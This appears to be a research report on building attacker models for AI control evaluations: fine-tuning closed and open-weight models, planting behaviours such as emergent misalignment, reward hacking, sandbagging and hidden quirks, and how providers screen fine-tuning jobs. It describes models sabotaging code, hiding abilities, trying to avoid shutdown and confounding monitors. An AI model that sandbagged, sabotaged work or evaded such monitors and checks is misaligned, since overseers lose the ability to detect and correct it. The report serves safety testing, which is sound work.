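Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite came out slightly later than 2.5 Pro, but it is a smaller model. Google released two other Gemini 4 models that November, and comparing with either would change the gap by only a few days.

The gaps in months probably understate the difference in ability, because some of the tunable models weren't their developers' best even when they were new. OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 two days after GPT-4.1, and Anthropic had larger Claude 3 models than Haiku. Progress since then has been fast, and the tunable models are many upgrades behind. In one such upgrade, from Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, the score on FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering benchmark, rose from 62.3% to 69.9% by Anthropic's own figures.

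The gap between the newest models and those outsiders can train grows with each new flagship unless providers open newer models to fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 will be two years old on 14 April 2027, the earliest date on which Microsoft might stop letting customers fine-tune it.

### Replacing the closed model with an open-weight one

The open-weight models that outsiders can train are much newer. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab runs Tinker, a service on which customers train such models using their own code. According to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the service launched with 14 models from the Qwen and Llama families and has since added more than 20, including models from DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. They range from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Several could be trained on the day they were released.

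Microsoft also tunes a few smaller open-weight models. It named Qwen3 32B, Ministral 3B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.3 70B when it announced them (the number before each "B" is the size in billions of parameters).

The open-weight models are much newer than the closed models that outsiders can still fine-tune. Thinking Machines Lab released its own open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026, 15 months after GPT-4.1 and four months before GPT-6.2 Astra. But newer models aren't always more capable. To choose between open-weight and closed models, a red team needs to know the capability lag, which is how long ago the best closed model was about as capable as today's best open-weight model.

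GPT-4.1 came out 19 months before OpenAI's current flagship and was no better than the best closed model of its time. The best open-weight model is therefore at least as capable as GPT-4.1 if it lags the best closed model by 19 months or less. For a team with access to GPT-5 through Microsoft, the threshold is 15 months. With a hypothetical lag of 6 months, a team that chose the open-weight model over GPT-4.1 would gain at least 13 months of progress, and its attacker would still start 6 months behind the flagship.

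This calculation wrongly treats capability as a single scale. An open-weight model could match a closed one on exam questions and be far worse at finding a flaw in a large program, so the lag on cyber tasks may differ from the general lag. A control evaluation about sabotaged software should use the lag in software and cyber work. The red team can estimate this lag with ordinary API access by giving each candidate, without fine-tuning, the legitimate tasks from the evaluation and comparing how many they complete.

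The lag may also grow. All eight models in TecAdmin's November list are closed, including Qwen4-Max from Alibaba, whose earlier Qwen models were among the first on Tinker. If developers of open-weight models don't release the weights of their strongest ones, outsiders will have to train weaker substitutes.

Training can make up for some of the lag behind frontier models on a narrow task. Thinking Machines Lab says its customers have trained models that beat frontier models at their own specialised work, including some kinds of coding. The company sells the training service, so the claim needs independent confirmation. It also reports that supervised fine-tuning raised the tool-use accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, from 42.9% to 63.2%. Accuracy reached 70.6% with a method in which expert demonstrations guide the model as it learns from its own answers.

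That is a large improvement from training alone, and attacking one particular set of safeguards is also a narrow task. But a substitute that improves greatly at the attack may still fail, because it has to do its assigned work competently throughout the test. Narrow training is less likely to supply that broader ability.

### Testing a safeguard and testing a particular model

Whether a substitute model can be used depends on the evaluation's purpose. Some evaluations test whether a safeguard can withstand a capable attacker, regardless of which model plays that role. Others test a claim about one closed model, such as a developer's statement that its new model isn't capable enough to get past the company's safeguards.

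An open-weight model is a fairly good substitute for a closed one when testing whether safeguards work in general. The safeguards process code, messages and requests, all of which an open-weight attacker can produce. If it gets past them, a stronger closed model could probably exploit the same weakness. The outside team can also publish the attacker's weights, or store them securely and share them with approved reviewers, so that others can repeat the test after the closed services have shut down.

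Open weights also make some safeguards easier to study. A team that has the substitute model's weights can build a monitor that reads that model's internal activity, which a closed service doesn't allow, and then attack the monitor. This would test the general approach but not a company's monitor for its own model, because the internal activity of different models doesn't correspond one to one.

Swapping in a substitute model can distort the results even when the safeguards read only text. Suppose a company has set its monitor's alarm threshold using normal work by its own closed model. The substitute might format code differently or explain itself at greater length, and the monitor might flag these habits as suspicious. The safeguards would then seem to catch more attacks than they would if the closed model were attacking. The red team can check for this by running the substitute on the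 same tasks with instructions to work honestly. If the monitor flags, say, 20% of the substitute's honest work but only 2% of the closed model's, its success against the substitute's attacks is weak evidence that it would catch the closed model's.

For a claim about a particular closed model, a successful attack is again more informative than a failed one. If a generally weaker substitute gets past the safeguards, the developer's claim looks doubtful, since the stronger model could probably do the same. The developer could object that the substitute was trained for this one task and its own model wasn't. That objection is reasonable if the claim concerns the model as released, but weak if the model might acquire the same skill during its ordinary training. If the substitute fails, this does little to support the claim, because the closed model may have abilities that the substitute lacks.

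A substitute is least useful for questions about a model's character, such as how readily it refuses or whether it makes a real effort when asked to attack, because these tendencies depend on the developer's own training. The same limit applies to research that plants a flaw in a model to see whether the company's auditors can find it. Finding the flaw in a Qwen model shows that the auditors' method can work, but not that it works on Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra.

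### Whether trained behaviour carries over

The case for substitutes would be stronger if the same training data produced the same behaviour in different models. There is some reason to expect this for simple habits, since training a small model on a larger one's saved answers can pass on some of the larger model's behaviour. But a small model that learns to match the larger one's answers on the training task may still behave differently on other tasks.

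Matching rates of a planted behaviour are also weak evidence that two models are alike. The two model organisms that Wang and colleagues compared showed the behaviour at matching rates but differed in general ability. Attacker models trained from different base models could also differ in how well they plan and how they react when an attack goes wrong.

While outsiders can still train a closed model, they can directly test whether an open-weight model is a good substitute for it. A team could train GPT-4.1 and an open-weight model on the same file, then run both attackers against the same safeguards. It should compare how often they succeed and whether they succeed on the same tasks. Two attackers could each succeed in 30 runs out of 100 but have only a few of those tasks in common, in which case neither would be a good guide to what the other can do.

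Close agreement would give the team some reason to rely on the open-weight attacker later. The evidence would be stronger if the agreement held for several training files and more than one pair of models. Even then, the closed model would be from 2025, and the newest models might respond differently to the same data. Only the developer, or someone with its permission, could extend the comparison to a current flagship.

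Time to run the comparison is also running out. At OpenAI, the team would have to be an active customer and finish all of it by 14 January 2027. Microsoft's existing customers have until at least April to train GPT-4.1. Everyone else could try the comparison with Gemini 2.5, if Google still accepts tuning jobs for that model.

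## What behaviour can supervised fine-tuning produce?

A team that can still train GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 will probably use supervised fine-tuning, the only method both OpenAI and Google offer for these models. In published experiments, a few thousand examples were enough to give a model a new disposition, and a single example sometimes recovered an ability that the model was hiding. There is much less evidence that a model can learn, by imitating examples, to attack better than whoever supplied them.

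### Flaws planted through a commercial service

The best-known model organism made through a commercial service comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025). The researchers used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions the researchers had selected, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Researchers now call it "emergent misalignment" when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on many other subjects.

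Betley and colleagues also trained two comparison models, one on secure code and one on the same insecure code but in conversations where the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned. The second comparison is more informative because only the requests differed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a survey and benchmark of this kind of training data, found that the secure and insecure sets have less than 5% of their prompts in common, so the models trained on them could behave differently partly because of what the users asked.

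OpenAI researchers, who had GPT-4o's weights, got the same effect from other data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on bad advice about subjects such as car maintenance made the model broadly misaligned, while training on good advice about the same subjects didn't. A helpful-only version of GPT-4o changed in the same way, so the effect doesn't depend on prior safety training. When the misalignment came from insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples suppressed it completely. A group that plants a flaw through a fine-tuning API and then trains on ordinary conversations to repair something else should therefore measure the flaw again.

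*School of Reward Hacks* (2025) used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4.1 on examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the scoring. The training set contained about 1,000 short, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, with answers that exploited the stated scoring method. A comparison set paired the tasks with ordinary answers. The model trained on the exploitative answers then exploited scoring methods it hadn't seen. It also sometimes behaved badly in unrelated situations, for example by trying to avoid being shut down.

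Both experiments produced a model that would misbehave, which is part of what a red team needs. They didn't measure whether the model could defeat safeguards. A customer might be unable to repeat the experiments now, since providers screen training files.

The broad misalignment that fine-tuning can cause is hard to control. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that it appeared much more on some test questions than on others. They had access to the models' weights. For one training set, they tried different learning rate schedules but found no convincing case where the model learned the examples equally well and behaved better elsewhere. Customers of a fine-tuning service have even fewer settings to try. This could spoil a control evaluation, because an attacker model meant only to sabotage code might also become hostile in ordinary conversation,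 and a monitor could catch it for the hostility rather than the sabotage.

The effect isn't limited to code or to OpenAI's models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* lists 49 training files, 41 of which had been reported in earlier work to cause emergent misalignment. Its main experiments used only files with at least 4,000 examples, to make it less likely that a weak result reflected a shortage of data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses three open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each of 12 combinations of subject and task, it pairs a set of 4,100 misaligned examples with a set that has the same prompts but good answers, so any difference between the resulting models must come from the answers or from chance. A fine-tuning API customer could copy this design by paying for a second training job.

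### Flaws planted by researchers with the weights

Researchers who hold the weights have built many more model organisms. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 for *AuditBench* from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing a model with the behaviour. All 56 showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

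A customer of a fine-tuning service could reproduce most of the training that Sheshadri and colleagues did on conversations. They used ordinary chats, made one pass through the data, and computed the loss only on the assistant's messages. But their LoRA rank was 64, four times the largest adapter size Google offers for Gemini 2.5 Flash (if adapter size means rank). Their document method fits these services less well, since the services expect conversations.

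The next stage would be harder to copy. Many of the models admitted their hidden behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained a second adapter to make them less likely to do so and added it to the first. A customer couldn't add a second adapter this way and would have to continue training the same model on new conversations. The more effective version of this stage also used a training method that OpenAI's service doesn't offer.

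Planting a behaviour can damage a model's other abilities. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 organisms that another group had made from a two-billion-parameter open-weight model by supervised fine-tuning. On average, the organisms' conversation score was 85.7% of the original model's. Their written reasoning scored 46.7% for naturalness, on a scale where 100% means a judge can't tell it from the original's. The training data probably contributed, because it taught the models to answer with a bare "yes" or "no". One model gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. A red team could do similar damage by training its attacker only on final actions, without the ordinary work and explanation that surround them.

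Wang and colleagues retrained the same 80 organisms with DPO, which recovered much of the lost quality. Existing GPT-4.1 customers could try this too. Another of their remedies is to move the trained model part of the way back towards the original:

W_q = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

W₀ contains the original weights, W₁ contains the weights after training, and q, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the change that the model keeps. The researcher can try several values of q and pick one that preserves the planted behaviour with less damage. A customer of a fine-tuning service can't do this, and the nearest substitute is an earlier checkpoint.

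Training doesn't always damage an organism severely. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) tested models after each of three successive stages: training on documents, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The models kept almost all of their general knowledge and their ability to predict ordinary web text throughout. The first two stages made their preferences less consistent, but the loss was much smaller than in earlier organisms. Tests of this kind at every stage suggest that the researchers had the weights.

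The losses that would worry a red team most are in long tasks with tools. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained two open-weight Mistral models to have harmless quirks, such as switching between languages while reasoning. Both models then scored about ten percentage points lower on a set of hacking challenges. In the same project, training models to stop refusing harmful requests reduced their scores on most other tasks. Fine-tuning a model to carry out attacks it would otherwise refuse might therefore also make it a weaker attacker. A helpful-only model from the provider would avoid this problem.

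### Recovering an ability that a model hides

Fine-tuning can also reveal capabilities a model already had. This is useful to evaluators who suspect sandbagging, and to a red team whose attack model seems to be performing below its ability.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, devised a way to test elicitation when the right answer is known. They trained open-weight models with about seven billion parameters to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, they could measure the hidden ability. Then they tried to recover it without the password, by fine-tuning. One way to express the result is

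R = (a₁ − a₀) / (a_p − a₀)

where a₀ is the locked model's score, a₁ is its score after the attempt to unlock it, and a_p is its score with the password. R is 0 if fine-tuning achieved nothing and 1 if it recovered everything that the password reveals.

On programming and mathematics problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to bring R close to 1. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a worked solution contains much more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, so the examples didn't have to cover every topic.

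*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and with steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs. The researchers had the weights of their models and built some model organisms that were harder to unlock than ordinary password-locked ones. Prompting was enough to recover hidden ability on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the harder organisms.

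Taylor and colleagues, a group led from the UK AI Security Institute, tried elicitation under more realistic conditions. One team prepared five open-weight models, two of which hid some of their ability. A second team received the weights and had to work out which two. After 160 person-hours without training the models, it had classified one of the five correctly. It then got another 80 hours and permission to train them, and finished with two correct.

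That score is still poor, but it understates how well the training worked. The second team's main method was to train a model repeatedly on one correct solution to a task from the test. This restored the first sandbagging model's full performance, and the team identified that model. The team ran out of time before trying the method on the hacking challenges, the only tests where the other sandbagging model held back. When the researchers tried it after the game, training on one example raised that model's score by 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13, so R was about 2.7 and fine-tuning had evidently done more than undo the sandbagging.

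Fine-tuning sometimes improved honest models too. One gained ten points on difficult science questions, and a smaller model that the second team knew to be honest gained ten on a set of reasoning tasks. An improvement after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This doesn't matter to a red team building an attacker, because it wants the model's best performance, whatever limited it before.

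Fine-tuning may fail, however, if the red team's examples come from the wrong tasks. The model that sandbagged only on hacking challenges did no better on them after training on other tasks. By the same logic, an attacker that tries hard at ordinary programming but holds back on sabotage may need to be trained on examples of sabotage.

These experiments used models whose weights the researchers held, but a commercial service could run much the same procedure. OpenAI and Microsoft require at least ten training examples, which is a small obstacle. Taylor and colleagues picked whichever pass through the data gave the best score. A customer limited to the last three checkpoints could imitate this by running several jobs of different lengths.

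These successes may make fine-tuning look more powerful than it is. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, point out that further training easily removes the sandbagging from earlier model organisms, including password-locked ones. Unlocking them is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning would work on a more resistant model. Finke and colleagues built an organism from an open-weight Qwen model that resisted several kinds of retraining, but not all. Fine-tuning on a few examples could well fail on a real model that is equally resistant.

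### Who supplies the competent attacks?

In the best-documented successful experiments, a stronger model wrote the examples. All the researchers in the table had the weights of the model they trained.

| Work | Model trained | Source of the examples | Number of examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet | 3,000, plus 3,000 ordinary chats | Model adopted the behaviour |
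| Greenblatt and colleagues | 7B programming model | GPT-4 | Often one | Nearly full recovery |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | 7B programming model | Llama 7B, a weaker model | Up to several hundred | Partial recovery |
| Taylor and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Opus | One | Full recovery |

The third row matters most to a red team. Models trained on Llama 7B's answers did better than Llama 7B but often much worse than they could with the password, and more examples didn't close the gap. Models trained by imitation also learn mistakes, though Greenblatt and colleagues think these models outperformed Llama 7B because they couldn't reproduce all of its errors.

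Greenblatt and colleagues also apply the finding to a real safety evaluation. In 2024, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous cyber and weapons-related abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If weak demonstrations limit a stronger model's performance, a reassuring result from such a test is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A control evaluation would have the same problem if its attacker had learned from an older model's attacks.

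A red team that fine-tunes one of the best models available has no stronger model to provide example attacks to train on. If it fine-tunes GPT-4.1 through a service, a newer model could in principle write better attacks. But the public version of that model might refuse, and the helpful-only version that Sheshadri and colleagues used isn't on general sale.

People could write the attacks instead. Taylor and colleagues allowed their second team up to 16 demonstrations per test, as a stand-in for the small number that human experts might produce. Experts could feasibly write 16 good solutions to a programming puzzle, but 16 complete records of skilled sabotage would take them far longer, because each must also include hours of competent, legitimate work. Taylor and colleagues doubt that anyone can write ideal demonstrations for open-ended work such as research. They also warn that a model with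 its own style of reasoning might reason worse after copying somebody else's.

The easiest way for a red team to get training examples is to prompt the model to attack many times and keep the successful runs. If the prompted attacker succeeds in 5% of runs, a thousand runs would supply about 50 examples, which is around the number at which OpenAI says customers start to see improvement. Training on them could turn an attack that works occasionally into one that works often, but the training data would contain no attack that the prompted model hadn't already found. Good safeguards also leave few successes to collect, so examples are scarcest when the red team most needs a stronger attacker. To go further, the red team needs a method that learns from scores, such as reinforcement learning.

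The finding that one example was enough also doesn't predict how much training a model would need to show attack skill. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to do the hidden tasks well, so the ability was already fully developed and easy to elicit. They note that real models may differ in this respect. A model that has never practised evading a particular set of safeguards may not have a fully developed skill to elicit, and the red team would have to teach it.

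### How realistic is a planted flaw?

Critics of model organisms argue that a flaw planted by fine-tuning differs from one that arises in ordinary training, so success in finding the first kind is weak evidence of being able to find the second. The most direct evidence comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which examined 33 organisms built on seven open-weight models. When each organism and its original model processed the same unrelated web text, the difference in their internal activity often revealed the subject of the training. A model trained on false facts about baking, for example, showed traces of cooking vocabulary within the first few words of a text. An AI investigator with this information identified the general aim of the training more than twice as well as investigators that could only chat with the models, and was over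 30 times better at identifying specific details.

The traces seem to come from training on examples that all have something in common. Adding unrelated text to the training data mostly removed them, though in some cases the model learned the planted behaviour less well. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data indiscriminately, so the added text has to suit the model organism.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the objection more directly by imitating ordinary training. They used OLMo 2 1B, a small model with published weights and training data. In some versions, they mixed a harmless quirk, such as a preference for Italian food, into the data for one of the model's original training stages. In others, they added the quirk afterwards by SFT or DPO. They adjusted the training so that the versions showed each quirk about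 equally often. Tools for reading a model's internal activity often worked less well on the quirks from the original stage. This supports the critics, although the ranking of the other methods varied by quirk and tool.

Auditing results also vary widely among model organisms made entirely by fine-tuning. In AuditBench, an AI investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 51.3% of its attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers trained them. A company that tested its auditors only on the easiest group would measure a success rate more than twice as high as on the hardest.

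But planted flaws aren't always easier to find. Wang and colleagues found that one common tool for reading internal activity worked better on model organisms that had kept more of their original abilities, so damage from training can hide a flaw. Taylor and colleagues note that their sandbagging models had learned to underperform directly, without needing to reason about it. A real sandbagging model might have to reason about when to underperform, and its written reasoning could reveal the sandbagging. It might also adapt to attempts to expose it, which would make it harder to catch.

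Greenblatt and colleagues tested how many fine-tuning examples it takes to unlock a hidden ability. They compared small models that had learned to hide the ability from the start of training with others that learned to hide it later, through fine-tuning. The first group needed two to four times as many examples, though still fairly few. The models had only 18 million parameters and did a toy task, so the exact factor may not carry over to large models.

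Defenders of planted flaws reply that nobody can grade an auditor on a natural flaw whose true nature is unknown. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* raises this problem. A planted flaw also allows a comparison with a model that had matching training but no flaw.

The reply is convincing for comparing methods and for showing that a method fails. If auditors can't find a crude flaw in a model trained through a fine-tuning service, their company shouldn't expect them to find a subtle one. The reply is less convincing when the auditors succeed, because the flaw may have been unusually easy to see. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on models trained in many different ways, which at least shows how much the result depends on the training method. A service customer can vary the data and sometimes switch to DPO, but only the developer of a closed model can build a flaw into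 its original training, as Szablewski and colleagues did with OLMo.

An attacker model needs to be strong more than it needs to be natural, so much of this dispute doesn't affect it. The dispute does matter when a control evaluation uses a monitor that reads the attacker's internal activity, because the monitor might appear to catch attacks when it is responding to traces of the fine-tuning. To check, the provider could run the monitor on a second model, trained on the same tasks with honest work in place of the attacks. If the monitor flags both models equally often, it is detecting the fine-tuning rather than the attacks.

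## What do the providers' safety checks block?

OpenAI and Microsoft screen the training file before fine-tuning starts, then test the tuned model before the customer can use it. The categories they publish mostly concern harmful content, such as hate, violence and encouragement of self-harm. Neither company lists sabotage, deception of overseers or deliberate underperformance, the behaviors a control red team is more likely to want in a model. OpenAI's usage policies restrict some of this work, but in terms that are hard to interpret. Google and Amazon publish much less about how they check fine-tuning jobs.

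### Screening the training file

According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI automatically starts screening a file when the customer starts a job, not when the customer uploads the file. Large files take longer to screen, but a customer can reuse a file that has passed without waiting again. For reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI also screens the test file, so a red team can't keep its held-out examples from being screened.

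Customers whose files fail have posted the message they received. The message quoted in the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked* gives two possible reasons for a refusal. Either more of the examples break OpenAI's usage policies than the company tolerates, or the file tries to train the model to give answers that break them. OpenAI doesn't publish the limit on violating examples. The second reason seems to concern what the model would learn from the file as a whole, which could matter a great deal to a team trying to train a badly behaved model.

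Microsoft introduced its two checks in May 2024, when it opened GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public. According to *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements* (AliciaFrame, 2024), Microsoft added them because customers worried that fine-tuning would accidentally remove a model's safety training, and because the company wanted to stop people from deliberately adapting powerful models for harm.

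The file screening covers four types of harm: violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and fairness. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, if Microsoft finds such content above a "specified severity level", the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the harm types, with no charge for the job. Microsoft doesn't state the level. It says elsewhere that its default filter for text models in its catalogue blocks content of medium severity or higher, but the fine-tuning check may use a different level.

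### Testing the tuned model

After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories. OpenAI applies the same list to supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning:

- threatening harassment, hate, and threatening hate
- instructions for self-harm, and expressions of intent to self-harm
- sexual content, and sexual content involving minors
- violence
- advice on committing illicit acts
- propaganda
- "sensitive" data, "highly sensitive" data, and other advice that violates OpenAI's policies

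Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many of the evaluated examples in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment. One way to write the rule is

block the model if f_c / n_c > t_c for at least one category c

where n_c is the number of examples evaluated in category c, f_c is the number that fail, and t_c is the highest failure rate that OpenAI accepts. OpenAI tells the customer which categories failed, but it doesn't publish the thresholds, the number of examples or the prompts it uses.

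If a harmless model had a 1% chance of failing each of the 13 categories by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, its chance of failing at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 12%. The 1% is hypothetical, but a check that requires a model to pass every category has to be very accurate in each one to avoid blocking many harmless models.

Microsoft tests a tuned model by simulating a conversation with it and checking for the same four types of harm it checks for in the training file. The model fails if it produces harmful content "above an acceptable rate". For its safety evaluation tools in general, Microsoft defines a defect rate, the percentage of test cases that exceed a chosen severity. If the fine-tuning test uses this measure, the result depends on how severe an answer must be to count as harmful and what percentage of harmful answers is acceptable. The fine-tuning documentation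 gives neither threshold.

Microsoft runs the test in a private workspace, doesn't store the training data as part of it, and keeps only the verdict on whether the customer can deploy the model. This gives some protection to a red team with sensitive attack examples, but leaves little evidence to examine if the team thinks the verdict is wrong. The documentation covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, so researchers can't tell whether Microsoft uses the same thresholds for GPT-4.1.

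The test can catch a problem that isn't visible in the training file. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples that contained only code, and it became broadly misaligned. A provider could block a model like that for violence or harassment, and the team would lose a model organism because of a side effect it may not have wanted.

OpenAI's tests of customers' models are separate from its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling severe risks from its own models. When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler complained that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's customer guides still describe the 13-category test.

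### What Google and Amazon document

Google Cloud describes no safety screening of the training file or safety test of the finished model in its guide to tuning Gemini. The only evaluation it describes is an optional check of quality, such as fluency. Google might still run checks that it doesn't document. Its programming reference includes a field for the reason a training example was dropped, but Google Cloud doesn't say there whether safety can be a reason.

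The safety tools that Google describes act when somebody uses a model. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, they block certain prompts and answers but don't directly influence the model's behaviour. Customers can adjust the filters for some types of harm, such as harassment and dangerous content, but not the protection against child sexual abuse material.

If these filters apply to a tuned attacker, they could distort a control evaluation by blocking the attacker's output before it reaches the safeguards the team is testing. The team should record blocked outputs separately, as it would refusals, so that it doesn't credit the safeguards with stopping them.

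AWS, Amazon's cloud division, has offered Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku for fine-tuning and documents a check made on Anthropic's behalf. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues*, automated tests can flag a job as containing material "potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's third-party license terms". The page tells customers to compare their data with Anthropic's usage policies and to contact support if the error continues, but it doesn't list the categories that the tests cover. A separate help page, *How do I resolve errors when I fine-tune models on Amazon Bedrock?*, covers errors in access, permissions and data format but not refusals for harmful content. Neither page describes a safety test after training.

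| Provider | Check on the training file | Test of the tuned model | Published threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated, against its usage policies | 13 categories | None |
| Microsoft | Four types of harm | The same four types | None |
| Google | None documented | None documented | Not applicable |
| Amazon, for Claude | Automated, against Anthropic's terms | None documented | None |

### How the rules apply to a red team's data

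A red team has to consider the provider's usage policies as well as the categories in its automated checks. The policies are broader, and OpenAI's refusal message refers to them. The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) applies to the Google products and services that refer to it.

The table compares these rules with datasets that a control red team or a builder of model organisms might want to use. "Unclear" means that the rules could reasonably be read either way.

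| Training data | Relevant published rules | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work, or a harmless quirk such as mentioning quinces | None | Nothing forbids it |
| Deliberately poor answers on capability tests | None that name it | Not mentioned |
| Flattery, or agreement with users' wrong answers | Bans on some kinds of deception | Unclear |
| Sabotaged code in the team's own test environment | OpenAI's ban on compromising "another's system"; Google's ban on content that facilitates malware | Unclear |
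| Threats or hatred from a hostile character | OpenAI's and Microsoft's content categories | Blocked above an unpublished threshold |
| Answers that teach a model to assist with any harmful request | Several content categories; bans on getting around safeguards | Forbidden |
| Attacks on other people's computer systems | OpenAI's and Google's policies | Forbidden |
| Instructions for developing weapons | OpenAI's ban on weapons development | Forbidden |

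The companies may still block material that their lists don't mention. OpenAI's category for advice that violates its policies could cover almost anything the policies prohibit, and its file screening may check for things that OpenAI hasn't listed. Still, the lists suggest that both companies designed their checks mainly to stop models from producing harmful text for users. A record of an agent quietly sabotaging a software project is a different kind of material, and whether it is harmful may depend on what the agent was supposed to do.

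OpenAI's policy prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" but defines neither phrase. Both prohibitions seem to apply if an outside team trains an attacker to test OpenAI's own safeguards without an invitation. The case is less clear if the team built the safeguards itself and runs everything on its own computers. The word "our" suggests that the ban on circumvention covers only OpenAI's safeguards, but the team would still be doing safety testing that OpenAI hadn't asked for.

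The policy also permits "research" and "model evaluation and benchmarking", subject to its rules on training other models. A researcher could reasonably read this as permission to compare attackers, while OpenAI could reasonably call the same project unsolicited safety testing. Asking OpenAI beforehand would settle the matter, though it might not answer.

The November version also clarifies the limits on using OpenAI's models to train other models, which affects teams that move to open-weight attackers. Customers can't use OpenAI's outputs to prepare training data for models intended as "alternatives to or substitutes for" OpenAI's models, or use OpenAI's models to select training examples or supply rewards for such models. OpenAI is presumably worried about competing products, and an attacker used only in a laboratory doesn't compete with them. But a team might choose an open-weight attacker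 because it can stand in for an OpenAI model. If the team trained that attacker on example attacks written by OpenAI's models, it would need to know whether OpenAI counts the attacker as a substitute.

Google's policy is similarly unclear. It prohibits content that facilitates "circumvention of abuse protections or safety filters", such as manipulating a model to violate Google's policies. Training a model to misbehave might count as manipulation, although the example seems to be about using a model, not tuning one.

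### Jobs that users say were wrongly blocked

Several customers have publicly complained that providers blocked harmless jobs. These complaints can show how the checks sometimes behave, but not how often they are wrong, because people whose jobs pass have little reason to post and readers usually can't inspect the disputed files.

The customer who started the *Fine-tuning blocked* thread said OpenAI accepted a dataset for GPT-3.5 but refused it for GPT-4.1, its smaller versions and all the GPT-4o models. The customer described the data as clean and said OpenAI's public moderation model had flagged none of it. If the account is accurate, OpenAI applies different checks or thresholds to different base models. A red team therefore can't assume that a file accepted for one model will be accepted for another, which would complicate comparing attackers trained on the same data.

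In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer describes training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data analysis into a plan of steps. The tuned model failed OpenAI's safety tests. The customer then repeated an earlier job that had passed, with the same data, seed and settings, and that model failed too. A reply in the thread says that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem from recurring, and that the customer might need to wait a day or two before retrying. This suggests a fault in OpenAI's system rather than in the data.

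OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service for detecting harmful text and images, but it doesn't reliably predict whether a dataset will pass the fine-tuning checks. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer reports that the service flagged almost none of a dataset that OpenAI then refused for fine-tuning, and a second customer reports the same experience.

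Microsoft's customers have made similar complaints. Cohen (2024) reported in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* that Microsoft refused a fine-tuning dataset for violence, even after Cohen had removed the conversations that OpenAI's moderation service flagged. The data included film and television dialogue, so it may well have contained violent language. Cohen also complained that Microsoft hadn't identified the lines responsible.

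The complaint closest to safety research concerns a classifier, a model that sorts material into categories. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) wrote that Microsoft had approved the organisation to modify its content filters but still rejected the training data as violent. The error message gave the number 70, apparently the count of flagged lines. Ayala said the classifier needed these examples. Microsoft documents that customers can't modify the fine-tuning thresholds and that custom filter settings don't affect them, which supports this account. A research group training a monitor to recognise violent threats could have the same problem.

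### Error rates and exemptions

OpenAI and Microsoft give no error rate for either check in their fine-tuning documentation. The nearest published figures are for OpenAI's public moderation model, which OpenAI scored separately on each type of harmful text. Each score is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of flagged texts that are actually harmful) against recall (the share of harmful texts that the model flags) as the flagging threshold changes. A perfect model would score 1.

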